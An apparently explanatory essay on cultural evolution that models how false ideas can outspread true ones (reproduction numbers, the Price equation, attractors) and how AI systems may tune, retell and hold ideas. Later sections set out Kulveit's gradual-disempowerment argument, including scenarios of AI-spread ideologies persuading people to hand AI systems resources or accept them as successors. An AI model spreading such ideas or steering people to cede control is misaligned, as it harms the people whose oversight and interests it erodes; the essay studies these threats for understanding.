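# Selection for spread over truth among ideas shaped by AI

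## How ideas spread, last and change, and where AI enters

Cultural evolution is the study of how the beliefs, stories, norms and skills that people learn from one another become more or less common over time. An idea here means any belief, story, norm or argument that can pass from one holder to another (specialists say "cultural variant" or "cultural trait"). The field borrows its framework from biology, in which ideas vary, people pass them on, and some spread while others die out. An idea can spread in this framework without being true. How far the ideas that spread differ from the ones that are true is an old problem, and it has become more pressing now that AI systems also write, rank and retell ideas.

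The false belief that antibiotics cure colds competes with the true belief that they do nothing for a cold, because a virus causes it. Suppose a woman hears the false belief from a colleague who took some leftover antibiotics and felt better within the week, as he would have without them. Hearing it is exposure, and if she comes to believe it, that is adoption. She then holds the belief until she forgets it or a doctor corrects her, and in the meantime she may repeat it to a friend with a cough, perhaps in a slightly different form. The true belief spreads through the same steps, but there are fewer occasions to retell it, since hardly anyone tells a story about getting over a cold without antibiotics.

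Heylighen's *What makes a meme successful?* divides an idea's path from one person to another into four stages: assimilation, retention, expression and transmission. Some ideas are lost at each stage. To assimilate an idea, a listener has to notice, understand and accept it. Within hours, people forget most of what they take in during a day.

Variation, transmission and selection describe the same process at the scale of a population. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses these three terms to organise its account of AI and culture. Variation means that different ideas exist side by side, such as the two beliefs about antibiotics and the half-remembered versions of each. Transmission is the passing of an idea from one person to another through observation, teaching or talk. Selection changes which ideas are common, because some gain holders faster than others. Ideas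 also become common or rare by luck, which the field calls drift.

### Memes, learning biases and attractors

In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission, by analogy with the gene. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, fashions and scientific theories. He named three qualities that help a meme get copied: longevity, fecundity (how many copies it leaves) and copying-fidelity. He thought fecundity mattered much more than the lifespan of any single copy. He argued that memes compete for attention, because a brain can attend to only a few things at once, and for limited airtime and newspaper space. He stressed that talk of memes "trying" to spread was a figure of speech.

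Dawkins admitted that his analogy between ideas and genes was weak on copying fidelity, because people change ideas as they pass them on, and critics of memetics have raised this objection ever since. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose models of the 1980s helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, did not need such a close analogy. They started from the rules people use to choose what to learn. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) summarises the main ones. Under content bias, a person compares the available ideas and adopts one for its own qualities, such as working better or fitting what the person already thinks. Under conformity bias, the person adopts whatever most others hold. Under prestige bias, the person prefers to learn from people of high status.

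Acerbi (2023), in *Digital Culture*, illustrates the difference with hammers. A good hammer spreads because it is good, but a poor one may also spread if someone advertises it widely enough. Each of these biases can favor either the true or the false belief about antibiotics. The colleague's recovery makes the false belief a better story, which gives it a content advantage. If everyone in the office takes the pills, conformity favors the false belief too, while a respected doctor's influence favors the true one. People don't apply these rules blindly. Acerbi notes that they copy prestigious people mainly when prestige is associated with success at the task in hand.

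All of this assumes that the idea arrives more or less intact. Parents choosing a baby's name pick from existing names and leave the name unchanged. Hardly anyone retells *Cinderella* word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep coming back. The anthropologist Dan Sperber explained this stability by transformation, meaning change in an idea's content as people understand, remember and retell it. When the changes tend in one direction, retellings drift towards a particular form whatever form they started from, and that form is called a cultural attractor. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake while taking notes, so that the correct spelling survives because the student did not copy what the lecturer wrote. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021),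 in *Culture without copying or selection*, checked the logic by simulation. They scattered 100 items over a square and replaced them at every step with altered versions that tended to lie nearer the centre. The population became stable and remained so, with no faithful copying and no preference for some items over others.

Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction, whereas Acerbi and Mesoudi keep the two apart as ends of a continuum. According to *What are cultural attractors?*, most researchers now accept that both processes are needed. The distinction is worth keeping for questions about truth, because a false idea can become common through either process. People may prefer it to the true idea, or they may start with the true idea and turn it into the false one, as when "antibiotics help only if bacteria are involved" becomes, two conversations later, "antibiotics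 help with bad colds". An identity called the Price equation makes the distinction exact.

### A reproduction number for ideas

Epidemiologists summarise the spread of a disease in a single figure, the basic reproduction number, which is the average number of people whom one case infects in a population where everyone is still susceptible. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* lists its three main ingredients: the rate of contact, the chance of infection per contact, and the time for which a person stays infectious. Above 1 the disease can spread, and below 1, as *Infectious Disease Modeling* puts the rule, it is likely to die out. An idea has a number of the same kind:

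reproduction number = people told per week × chance that a listener adopts the idea × weeks held

The first two factors make up an idea's transmissibility, or how readily it passes to new holders. The third is its retention, or how long a holder keeps it. Multiplying transmissibility by retention gives the idea's fitness, the number of new holders it gains per present holder. Here is the calculation for the two beliefs about antibiotics, with invented figures.

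| Belief | People told per week | Chance of adoption | Weeks held | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: antibiotics do nothing for a cold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.0 |
| False: antibiotics cure a cold | 1 | 0.2 | 12 | 2.4 |

The false belief convinces half as large a share of its listeners as the true one does, but its holders repeat it twice as often, so each belief gains 0.2 new holders a week per current holder. The false belief has the higher number because people hold it two weeks longer. If they repeated it only as often as the true one, its number would be 1.2, far below the true belief's.

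Since both numbers are above 1, either belief would spread among people who had heard neither. The two compete once open listeners run short. The model assumes that nobody holds both beliefs at once, and that anyone who drops one is open to either again. On its own, the true belief would grow until half the population was uncommitted. Each holder would then find half as many open listeners as at the start and win exactly one replacement (2 × 0.5 = 1). If a few holders of the false belief arrived at that point, each would win 1.2 replacements (2.4 × 0.5), so the false belief would spread. If the false belief were established first, it would settle with about 42% of people uncommitted. Each new holder of the true belief would then win only about 0.83 replacements, and the true belief would die out. In this simple model, an advantage of one fifth is enough for the false belief to replace the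 true one. The model leaves out doctors and anyone else whose job is to keep repeating the true belief, whether or not it makes a good story.

Heylighen wrote down a forerunner of this number, with fitness as the product of the success rates at his four stages:

F = A × R × E × T

A is the share of encounters that end in assimilation, and R is the share of assimilated ideas that stay in memory. E is the number of times a holder expresses the idea, and T is the number of copies of each expression that reach potential new holders. If any factor is zero, the product is zero. A and R are proportions, so they cannot exceed 1, while E and T have no upper limit. An assimilation rate of 50% can at most double, whereas a printing press or a broadcast can multiply T by thousands. Heylighen concluded that selection has probably been strongest at the transmission stage since the arrival of mass media.

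He also conceded that nobody had a method for working out the four values from an idea's characteristics, and this remains a problem. Even for diseases, contact rates differ from place to place, so an idea's reproduction number applies only to a particular population. Growth also slows as fewer potential holders remain, which produces the S-shaped curve in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Meme fitness*.

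Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, measured the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation introduced in the late 1940s. They went through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page, counted the authors who used the diagrams, and fitted epidemic models to the counts. The simplest model gave best-fit reproduction numbers of about 12 for the United States, 50 for Japan and 6 for the Soviet Union, which would be high even for a disease. The numbers were high because physicists kept using the diagrams for so long, not because they adopted them quickly. On the American estimates, a physicist who used the diagrams won over a new user only about once every two years, but went on using them for some 22 years.

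The exact values deserve little trust. The American and Japanese counts cover only six years, so a working life of 22 years is an extrapolation within limits that the modellers set. A second model, which allowed for a period of learning, raised the American figure to 38 years and the Japanese one to 150. In both models, the idea spread mainly because people retained it for a long time. Bettencourt and colleagues expect this of ideas in general, because people often seek ideas out, whereas they avoid diseases, and no immune system clears an idea from the mind.

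### Persuasion, retelling and retention

Discussions of "viral" or "persuasive" content tend to run together three things that the reproduction number keeps apart.

Persuading one listener is only the second of the three factors. An experiment in which people read a message and then report whether they changed their minds measures that factor but not the other two. Heylighen's example of persuasion without retention is a foreign listener who hears a news item about an election in Swaziland, understands and believes it, but cannot recall it a week later.

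People can pass on an idea without believing it. Fog (2023), in *Whatever happened to memetics?*, describes a Facebook message which claimed that a March with five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays comes once in 823 years, and which promised money within four days to anyone who forwarded it. In fact, March had this pattern in both 2019 and 2024. Fog reports that people shared the message more than a million times in one week. Most of them may not have believed it, since forwarding took one click and the message threatened anyone who did not. Acerbi lists other reasons for sharing something one does not believe: to amuse friends, to show which side one is on, to ask whether it is true, or to say that it is false. Share counts are therefore poor evidence of adoption but better evidence of exposure, which matters because the next reader may take seriously what the last one forwarded as a joke.

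Retention is the hardest of the three to observe, as it takes time, and the Feynman case suggests that it can matter most.

### Four places where AI acts

AI can act on this process at four points. The first is the writing of variants. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of Go. Professional play, as scored by a strong program, hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved abruptly after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players adopted some of the machine's moves and began to develop new ones of their own. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a laboratory version with 30 populations, each made up of five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines filled three of the eight places in the first generation. The strategies they found persisted after the machines were gone, provided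 that people could easily learn and pass them on but would rarely have found them unaided. In both cases the new ideas were good and people could see this from a score, which they cannot do for most beliefs about health or politics.

AI also determines which existing ideas reach whom, through the recommender systems behind social media feeds and shopping sites. These systems add no ideas of their own, but they directly change the first factor of the reproduction number. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call them cultural gatekeepers and point out that their designers build them to maximise engagement, which is different from maximising accuracy.

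A third point of entry is retelling. A chatbot that summarises an article or answers a question puts ideas in its own words, so it can change them as a human narrator does, and the same model may do this for millions of readers. Han and colleagues warn that biases in these systems then shape which parts of a story are emphasised and which are left out. If a model's retellings drift in a consistent direction, the model has its own attractors, which may differ from human ones.

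Finally, AI systems hold ideas, either in the data that developers train them on or in a memory that persists between conversations. Brinkmann and colleagues describe language models as reservoirs of knowledge, and Han and colleagues call them "reservoirs and conduits" of culture. These descriptions don't measure how long an idea lasts. Still, there is reason to think that AI systems retain ideas differently from people, because a person forgets week by week, whereas a model with fixed weights keeps what it has absorbed until someone retrains or replaces it. What the model writes in the meantime can enter the training data of its successors.

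People in turn select among AI systems, by rating their answers during training and by choosing one product over another. A system that learns from audience response will produce more of whatever got the response, so an idea "tuned by AI" may have no author who intended it to spread. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) notes that researchers measure culture with the same models that companies use to act on it, and argues that prediction is now getting worse as measurement improves.

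### Two questions and three positions

Would ideas that AI has tuned to spread and be retained outcompete true ones? Could ideas that make their holders resist further persuasion become permanent?

One position, which draws on memetics and the Boyd and Richerson tradition, is that selection favours whatever raises the reproduction number, so stronger tuning will make false ideas more common wherever truth does not raise it. A second position draws on cultural attraction theory and on research into epistemic vigilance, the habits by which people check a message and its source before believing it. On this view, minds and institutions filter and reshape what reaches them in ways that keep truth competitive. The third position concerns lock-in, where a belief is dominant and contrary evidence or argument no longer dislodges it. On this view, a belief that makes its holders harder to argue out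 of it could reach that state and stay there.

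## The case that selection favours spread over truth

Dawkins argued that an idea can do well because it is good at spreading, whether or not it benefits the people who hold it. For example, he said a gene for celibacy would soon disappear, but the idea of celibacy can thrive because a priest with no family to look after has more time to influence the young. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Susan Blackmore took the argument further in the 1990s. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett argued that an idea's power to replicate has no necessary link to its value to people, although he hoped that people spread most ideas because they value them. In *The Meme Machine*, Blackmore described religions as bundles of ideas that spread better together than apart, partly because they are presented as the truth. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes a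 similar distinction, treating cultural fitness as a person's influence on the minds of the next generation, which need not be related to how many children that person has.

Selection can favour spread over truth even if people don't prefer falsehoods. Fog compares two explanations of a hit song, that people like the melody and that the melody is catchy. Both describe the same facts, but the second focuses on the properties that make one song spread further than another. For beliefs, truth need not be one of those properties. According to Fog, truth makes no difference to a belief's spread as long as people have no easy way to prove or disprove it, and the whole case depends on this condition. For example, someone who takes antibiotics for a cold and recovers can't easily find out that she would have recovered anyway.

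### Heylighen's criteria for a successful idea

Heylighen tried to list the properties that matter and arrived at 17 criteria, sorted into four families by what does the selecting.

| Family | What does the selecting | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The outside world | Distinctiveness, invariance, controllability |
| Subjective | The individual who takes in the idea | Novelty, simplicity, coherence, utility |
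| Intersubjective | Dealings between people | Group utility, authority, formality, conformity, expressivity, publicity |
| Meme-centred | The idea's own structure | Self-justification, self-reinforcement, intolerance, proselytism |

Truth affects selection mainly through the objective criteria. According to an essay in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts festival, these criteria determine whether an idea reliably predicts events in the outside world. Invariance means that a phenomenon recurs however people look at it, and controllability means that it responds to what they do. Truth also affects utility and coherence to some extent, since people tend to drop advice that keeps failing and to resist claims that clash with what they know. Even so, the false belief about antibiotics appears to meet the controllability criterion, because the patient takes the pills and the cold goes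 away.

The meme-centred criteria have no connection with the outside world. A belief is self-justifying if its parts support one another, and self-reinforcing if it leads its holder to rehearse it, as in prayer or meditation. It is intolerant if it keeps out rival ideas, and proselytising if it encourages its holder to pass it on. Heylighen calls ideas that succeed in these ways "selfish" or "parasitic", though he notes that such an idea can also be useful and that religions often mix the two. He predicts only that, other things being equal, an idea that scores higher on any criterion will become more common. He doesn't weight the criteria, so the list doesn't show whether intolerance and proselytism count for more than accuracy.

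A better reason to expect falsehoods to have an advantage is that a liar has more material to choose from. Fog reports that the most successful memes tend to involve food, sex, danger and the protection of children. The Pizzagate story, a fabrication that American politicians abused children under a pizza restaurant, has all four. A truthful reporter can include these elements only if they were part of the events. The most contagious version of any story must spread at least as well as the most contagious true version, because the true versions are only some of the versions available. The two spread equally well if audiences punish falsehood so heavily that the most contagious version is true. AI makes it easier to search through versions, and El and Zou have trained language models on the reactions of simulated audiences to test how this search affects accuracy.

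### The Price equation

Memetics faded, and its journal closed in 2005. Fog partly blames long disputes about what counts as one unit of culture. The case for selection does not need such a unit. In 1970 George Price published an equation that describes change in any population whose members have a measurable characteristic and leave successors. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* points out that researchers use it for culture as well as for biology.

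In a population of beliefs, each person's belief counts separately. Let z be a belief's accuracy and w the number of copies it leaves after some period, say a month. The original counts as a copy if its holder still believes it, so w reflects retention as well as transmissibility. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts surviving animals the same way. Let Δz be the average difference in accuracy between a belief and its copies. A bar over a letter, or an E before an expression, means the average over the population.

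Each belief leaves w copies, whose average accuracy is z + Δz. The average accuracy of the next population is therefore the total accuracy of all the copies divided by their number:

new mean z = E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄

Subtracting the old mean and separating the parts gives:

change in mean z = [E(wz) − w̄z̄] / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if accurate beliefs tend to leave more copies than inaccurate ones, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. So the equation becomes:

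change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The change in average accuracy is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. *Price's equation made clear* describes selection as the change that comes from some things becoming more frequent than others, and transmission as all other change. For beliefs, transmission is the change in content during retelling, which is zero if people pass every belief on intact.

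Suppose it is zero, and half the beliefs in a population are true (z = 1) and half are false (z = 0). Each true belief leaves 1.0 copies and each false one leaves 1.2, the same ratio as between the two antibiotic beliefs' reproduction numbers of 2.0 and 2.4. The average number of copies, w̄, is 1.1. E(wz) is 0.5, because only the true half contributes to it, and w̄z̄ is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. The covariance is therefore −0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives a change of −0.045, so the true share falls from 50% to 45.5%. Counting the beliefs gives the same answer, because 50 true and 50 false beliefs become 50 true and 60 false, and 50 out of 110 is 45.5%. After ten rounds the true share is about 14%.

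If the numbers were swapped, the true share would rise to 54.5%. Under selection alone, accuracy rises when its covariance with spread is positive and falls when it is negative. The equation holds in either case, so showing that selection favours falsehood requires measuring the covariance.

Truth and spread can covary negatively even if nobody pays attention to truth. Suppose there are 30 true and 30 false stories, and 10 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones are vivid. People respond only to vividness, so each vivid story leaves 1.3 copies and each plain one leaves 1.0. The true stories then leave 33 copies and the false ones 36, and the true share falls from 50% to 47.8%. If an AI system tunes the presentation of the vivid stories until each leaves 1.6 copies, the true share after one round is 46.2%, although the system has no information about which stories are true. If 20 of the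 true stories and 10 of the false ones had been vivid, the same tuning would have raised the true share to 53.8%. Tuning for spread amplifies whatever relation already exists between truth and the qualities that audiences respond to. This may not hold if the system also invents new stories, because a liar has a wider range of stories to choose from than someone limited to the truth.

### Why the fitter idea displaces its rival

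A belief's share can fall while its number of believers grows, as long as there are new people to convince. Once they run short, two contradictory beliefs face what ecologists call competitive exclusion, in which one of two species that live on exactly the same resource eventually replaces the other. The resource here is people who hold neither belief.

The number of people who hold an idea stays steady when the share of open listeners equals 1 divided by the idea's reproduction number. That share is 50% for the true antibiotic belief and about 42% for the false one. The idea that needs fewer open listeners wins, because it keeps growing after its rival has begun to shrink.

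The false belief displaces the true one slowly. Both beliefs gain 0.2 new holders per existing holder each week when everyone is open, and a shortage of listeners cuts both rates equally. But they lose holders at different rates. People hold the true belief for ten weeks on average, so a tenth of its holders drop it each week, compared with a twelfth for the false belief. This gap of about 1.7 percentage points a week doubles the ratio of false believers to true ones about every 42 weeks. Starting from one false believer for every 99 true ones, the two groups would be equal in size after a little over five years.

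Such a small gap is also easy to reverse. If doctors persuaded one in fifty holders of the false belief to abandon it each week, on top of the ordinary losses, its reproduction number would fall to about 1.9 and the true belief would win. The result also depends on the assumption that a holder of one belief can't adopt the other. Heylighen's criterion of intolerance describes ideas that meet this assumption by excluding their rivals. Ideas that don't contradict each other can persist in the same minds indefinitely, as beliefs in antibiotics and chicken soup do.

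### Kulveit's argument about ideas that ruin their holders

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that ideas' dependence on humans has limited how harmful a successful idea can be, and that AI could remove this limit. Kulveit begins with recipes for Black Forest cake. Some versions taste better, some use local ingredients, and some now photograph well for Instagram, but none is millions of words long or kills the cook. People hardly notice these limits because every recipe so far has had to be one that humans could remember and cook.

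The essay's main example is the cattle-killing of 1856–57 among the Xhosa, a people of what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. A young woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved, and survivors had to seek help from the British colonists. Kulveit observes that nobody believes the prophecy today, and concludes that it disappeared along with the community it destroyed.

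Kulveit compares this with the trade-off between virulence and transmission in epidemiology, where a pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly has little time to infect others. The same trade-off affects an idea's reproduction number. A more extreme belief may lead its holders to tell more people but also ruin them, which shortens the time they hold it. If a fanatical version of a belief tripled the rate at which holders told others but cut the time they held it to a fifth, its reproduction number would fall by 40%. Kulveit infers that the worst ideologies to have lasted are those that direct their harm at some other group.

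The trade-off no longer holds when a pathogen lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another. Its success does not depend on the second species, so selection does not limit how deadly it is there. Kulveit thinks ideas will soon be in this situation, with AI systems as the main hosts and people as the occasional ones. If AI systems spread an idea, the third factor in the reproduction number is how long those systems keep repeating it, and ruining its human believers does not shorten that time.

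Kulveit gives a harmless early example. In May 2024, Google's AI began advising people to put glue in their pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about the result, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit thinks ideas that convince people to pour resources into the AI systems that spread them are a more plausible danger than mass self-destruction like the Xhosa's.

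Writing had already loosened the limit, because an idea in a book can outlast everyone who believed it, in the same way that anthrax survives for years in the soil as spores after killing the animals it infects. Unlike books, AI systems can answer a reader's doubts, produce new versions of an idea and pass on the ones that work.

### The cattle-killing in the historians' account

Kulveit's figures agree with the standard history. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, also gives 400,000 cattle killed and 40,000 people dead, and adds that at least another 40,000 left home in search of food. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, inferred that about 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle. He based this on the fall during 1857 in the number of men living in the seven worst-affected chiefdoms of British Kaffraria, the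 annexed part of the country.

The belief was less strange in its setting than Kulveit's brief account makes it look. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived on a ship from Europe in 1853, had killed perhaps 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief lost 2,400 out of 2,500. Many people were already slaughtering their herds before the disease could kill them, so they gave up less by obeying the prophecy than the owner of a healthy herd would have. Chief Anta, whose cattle never caught the disease, took no part. Chief Feni refused for almost a year, then started killing his cattle in April 1857, when lungsickness reached his herd, even though the prophecy had already failed several times. Peires concludes that the movement could not have happened without the disease, but that the disease was not enough by itself, since the neighbouring Mfengu lost 90% or more of their cattle and nearly all of them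 refused to join the killing.

Historians still argue over the causes of the cattle-killing. The University of Cape Town report *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (2022) describes a dispute between Peires and Helen Bradford, who calls for closer attention to Nongqawuse herself and to the prophecies' criticism of Xhosa society. The historian JJ Klaas argues in eNCA's *Colonial narratives* that the killing was meant to stop the cattle disease. On any of these readings, people had reasons to find the prophecy credible. Peires even suggests that it proved fatal because it was so rational and appropriate.

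The way the belief ended matters more for Kulveit's argument. Nongqawuse promised the resurrection for mid-August 1856. When it did not come, the movement survived, and it survived further disappointments in November, January and February, because she and her uncle could blame the minority who had kept their cattle. It collapsed after a last disappointment in May 1857. By then starvation had killed many believers, but a public prediction had also failed five times, and few cattle were left to kill. Many believers were still alive when they gave up the belief. Failed predictions are a different limit from the one in Kulveit's analogy. This limit would still apply if AI systems carried the idea, but only if the idea made predictions people could check, so an ideology that sets no date for its promises would escape it.

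Parts of the prophecy predated the disaster and survived it. The prophet Nxele had called for the slaughter of red cattle in the 1810s and promised that the dead would rise, and Mlanjeni had called for the sacrifice of yellow and dun-coloured cattle around 1850. Peires finds that the expectation of a redeemer remained powerful well into the twentieth century, and Wenzel's *Bulletproof* traces the prophecy through later South African literature. The instruction to kill every animal disappeared, but the hope behind it persisted. A harmful idea can therefore lose the part that ruins its holders and survive, much as a pathogen may become milder. This fits Kulveit's trade-off better than outright extinction does.

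### Culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*

The essay develops one part of a longer argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contends that people could lose control of their economies, states and cultures step by step, without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that these institutions serve human interests tolerably well largely because they need human workers, taxpayers and audiences, and that AI could end that need.

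Kulveit and colleagues base their account of culture on Boyd and Richerson's framework, in which some ideas spread because they benefit the people who adopt them, as a useful craft technique does, and others because they exploit psychological weaknesses or coerce people. Groups with very harmful ideas tended to lose to other groups, and their ideas disappeared with them. Harmful customs that persisted usually offered some compensating benefit. People also steer their culture on purpose, through schools, criticism and content moderation. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but culture still depended on people. AI is the first technology that could replace human thinking at every stage.

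They expect two changes, which need to be assessed separately. One is in the direction of selection, which could shift towards ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on, or that benefit those systems. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona of Microsoft's chatbot that users made famous. This change would matter much only if AI systems carry culture in their own right.

The other change is speed, which would be a problem even if people remained the only audience. AI could generate and test versions of a conspiracy theory or a political story far faster than people can, and so find weaknesses in human judgement sooner. Societies have learned over decades to recognise spam and crude propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues call such learned defences "cultural antibodies" and worry that new variants will arrive before the defences do. In Price equation terms, more rounds of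 selection would happen before anyone corrected a negative covariance. Speed could help accuracy just as much if AI also checked claims faster.

In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, human culture flourishes but has little influence. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America today, many of which have new means of expression but are marginal in the states around them. In the worse outcome, most culture passes between AI systems, people can't follow it, and an ideology hostile to humans could persist because it no longer depends on them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios like these assume that AI progress continues without interruption.

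### Objections and replies

An idea that can spread without people is under less pressure to spare them. Readers of Kulveit's essay objected that this makes greater harm possible but not likely, since most ideas that evolved among AI systems might concern matters of no consequence to anyone else. Kulveit's answer is that people control computing power, money and attention, so an idea that gets people to hand these over will leave more copies than one that does not. This is a reason to expect exploitation, but only by ideas that depend on such resources to spread and are good at obtaining them. Another reader doubted that ideas would serve their hosts' interests so closely. Poisonous elixirs of immortality remained popular in China for centuries because the harm to their users had little effect on the spread of the recipe. Ideas selected among language models might likewise exploit quirks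 of those models without increasing the models' power.

The argument may also predict more harm than has occurred. Most of the world's ideas never needed Xhosa holders, yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. One reader objected that if independence from a group made ideas dangerous to it, the world's ideas should have evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa. Someone replied in the same discussion that "indifferent" is the right word for such ideas, and that a belief which arises in Xhosa country does need Xhosa holders, since they are most of the people it could reach. History partly supports both sides. British colonial doctrine spread among people who lost nothing when the Xhosa lost their land, and it did the Xhosa great harm, as Kulveit's remark about outward-directed ideologies would predict, but it did not destroy them.

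A comment under *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* distinguishes the spread of ideas among AI systems from their spread to people. Evolution among AI systems could produce an idea that is very harmful to people, because no human carrier has to survive it. But selection for success among AI systems does not make an idea convincing to people, just as most animal viruses are poor at infecting humans. The advice about glue, by contrast, came from a human joke and sounded like something a person might write. The danger therefore depends on how persuasive AI systems are to people, as well as on what they pass to one another.

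When one reader complained that much of the writing on the subject was too abstract and asked for concrete examples, Kulveit listed six scenarios. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources. They might agree to upload their minds to computers, to "merge" with AI on terms that leave them as puppets, or to plug themselves into machines that supply constant pleasure. An AI-mediated culture might gradually restrict human freedom in the name of preventing harm. Or an ideology might claim to have solved morality and demand sacrifices for more or less random ends. Kulveit said little in the list about how most of a population would reach these outcomes. One critic accepted that many people might squander their wealth in such ways but saw no special crisis, because people who merely use vast resources unimaginatively could forgo far more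 value than people misled by an AI-made idea.

Social media platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them are sensible or prosperous. A sceptical reader pointed out that the consequences so far have not threatened human existence. The same reader thought mild versions of the danger likely, but put the chance of an existential one at about 10% if people have trustworthy AI advisers. Social media is only a partial test, because people still write much of what circulates there and are the audience, so they still limit which ideas spread.

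Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is quoted in the discussion, concedes that groups which promote an anti-human ideology might no longer lose out in competition, but he argues that people would still reject the ideology. He says they have strong instincts against dying, expects them to own great wealth, and thinks they would prefer to deal with AI systems that are good for them. A commenter in the thread calls the idea that money protects people from memes "empirically extremely wrong", because culture helps to determine what people want to buy. The commenter cites the philosopher Will MacAskill, who has persuaded many people to give away money and change careers without superhuman persuasion. Kulveit makes a similar point about politics, arguing that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle if they had held a vote.

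Davidson's defence works best against harms that people recognise. Kulveit expects the loss of human influence to "feel fine" because the culture of the time will explain why it is good. People's contentment therefore can't count as evidence against this theory, and critics would need other evidence, such as whether people can still change course when they want to.

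## The case that human minds and institutions keep truth competitive

Dan Sperber and researchers in his tradition hold that people rebuild an idea each time they learn or retell it, and that they check what others tell them before believing it. This conflicts with the assumption behind the case for selection, that beliefs change little as they pass from person to person. In the worked example of the Price equation, the transmission term was set to zero, meaning that retelling changed nothing, so all that mattered was which beliefs left more copies. If Sperber and these researchers are right, the transmission term may outweigh selection, and it may favour the truth.

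### Why people rarely copy ideas

Memetics treats ideas as things that people copy, as cells copy genes. Claidière and colleagues dispute this with the example of a child learning the word "dog". The child can imitate the sound but cannot see or hear the meaning, and has to work out from a remark about one terrier that the word covers all dogs and no cats. Similarly, a listener pieces together a folktale from several tellings, then composes a new telling from what she remembers.

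This makes it puzzling that stories and customs stay recognisable for centuries. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) explains this with the analogy of a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If each copy is fed back in, the page eventually turns black. Every later copy is then perfect, and someone who saw only those copies would think the machine worked. Morin suggests that people similarly look like good copiers because the traditions that last are the ones human minds already tend to produce. Hearing a tale from several people also helps preserve it, since this makes up for any one person's mistakes.

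Claidière and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary English-speaking community that borrows the Latin word "data". Some people say "dar-ta" and others "day-ta". Neither pronunciation is better at producing more of its own kind. But "day-ta" fits the sounds of English better, so people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", and the reverse seldom happens. "Day-ta" starts at one use in a thousand and settles at 86%.

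The same can happen to the content of a claim. Suppose people retell two versions of the advice on antibiotics, a careful one ("they help only if bacteria are involved") and a simple one ("they help with bad colds").

| Version heard | Retold as careful | Retold as simple |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 30% |
| Simple | 10% | 90% |

If c is the share of careful versions now, the share after one more retelling is:

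new c = 0.7c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.6c

The careful version's share, c, stops changing when c = 0.1 + 0.6c, which gives c = 25%. If everyone begins with the careful version, its share falls to 70%, then 52%, then 41%, and after ten retellings it is within half a point of 25%. If everyone begins with the simple version, the careful version's share rises to 10%, then 16%, then 20%, and approaches the same 25%. There is no selection here, because each hearing leads to exactly one retelling, whichever version was heard. The final mix depends only on how people alter what they hear, not on the starting mix.

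### Correction in the Price equation

In the earlier example, half of the beliefs were true and left 1.0 copies each, while the false ones left 1.2, and selection cut the true share by 4.5 percentage points in one round. Now suppose that 10% of the copies of false beliefs come out true because somebody notices the mistake, like the student who corrects the lecturer's spelling. The average change in accuracy, Δz, is then 0.1 for false beliefs and zero for true ones, and the transmission term becomes:

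E(wΔz) / w̄ = (0.5 × 1.2 × 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.055

Selection lowers the true share by 4.5 percentage points and correction raises it by 5.5, so it rises by about one point overall. The 50 true and 50 false beliefs produce 50 true and 60 false copies. People then correct 6 of the false copies, which makes 56 of the 110 copies true, or 50.9%.

If the same rates continue, the share of beliefs that are true levels off at 60%. With a correction rate of 5%, it would gradually fall to 30%. With a correction rate above one in six, false beliefs would leave fewer uncorrected copies than true ones and would die out. If stronger tuning of an AI system raised the number of copies of each false belief from 1.2 to 1.5, people would have to correct more than a third of those copies to eliminate the belief.

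All this assumes that people turn falsehoods into truths and never the reverse. If they also garble 10% of the true copies, the two kinds of change nearly cancel, and the true share falls by 3.6 points in the first round. So the case needs evidence that people tend to make ideas more accurate, not just that they change them.

### Attractors that are false

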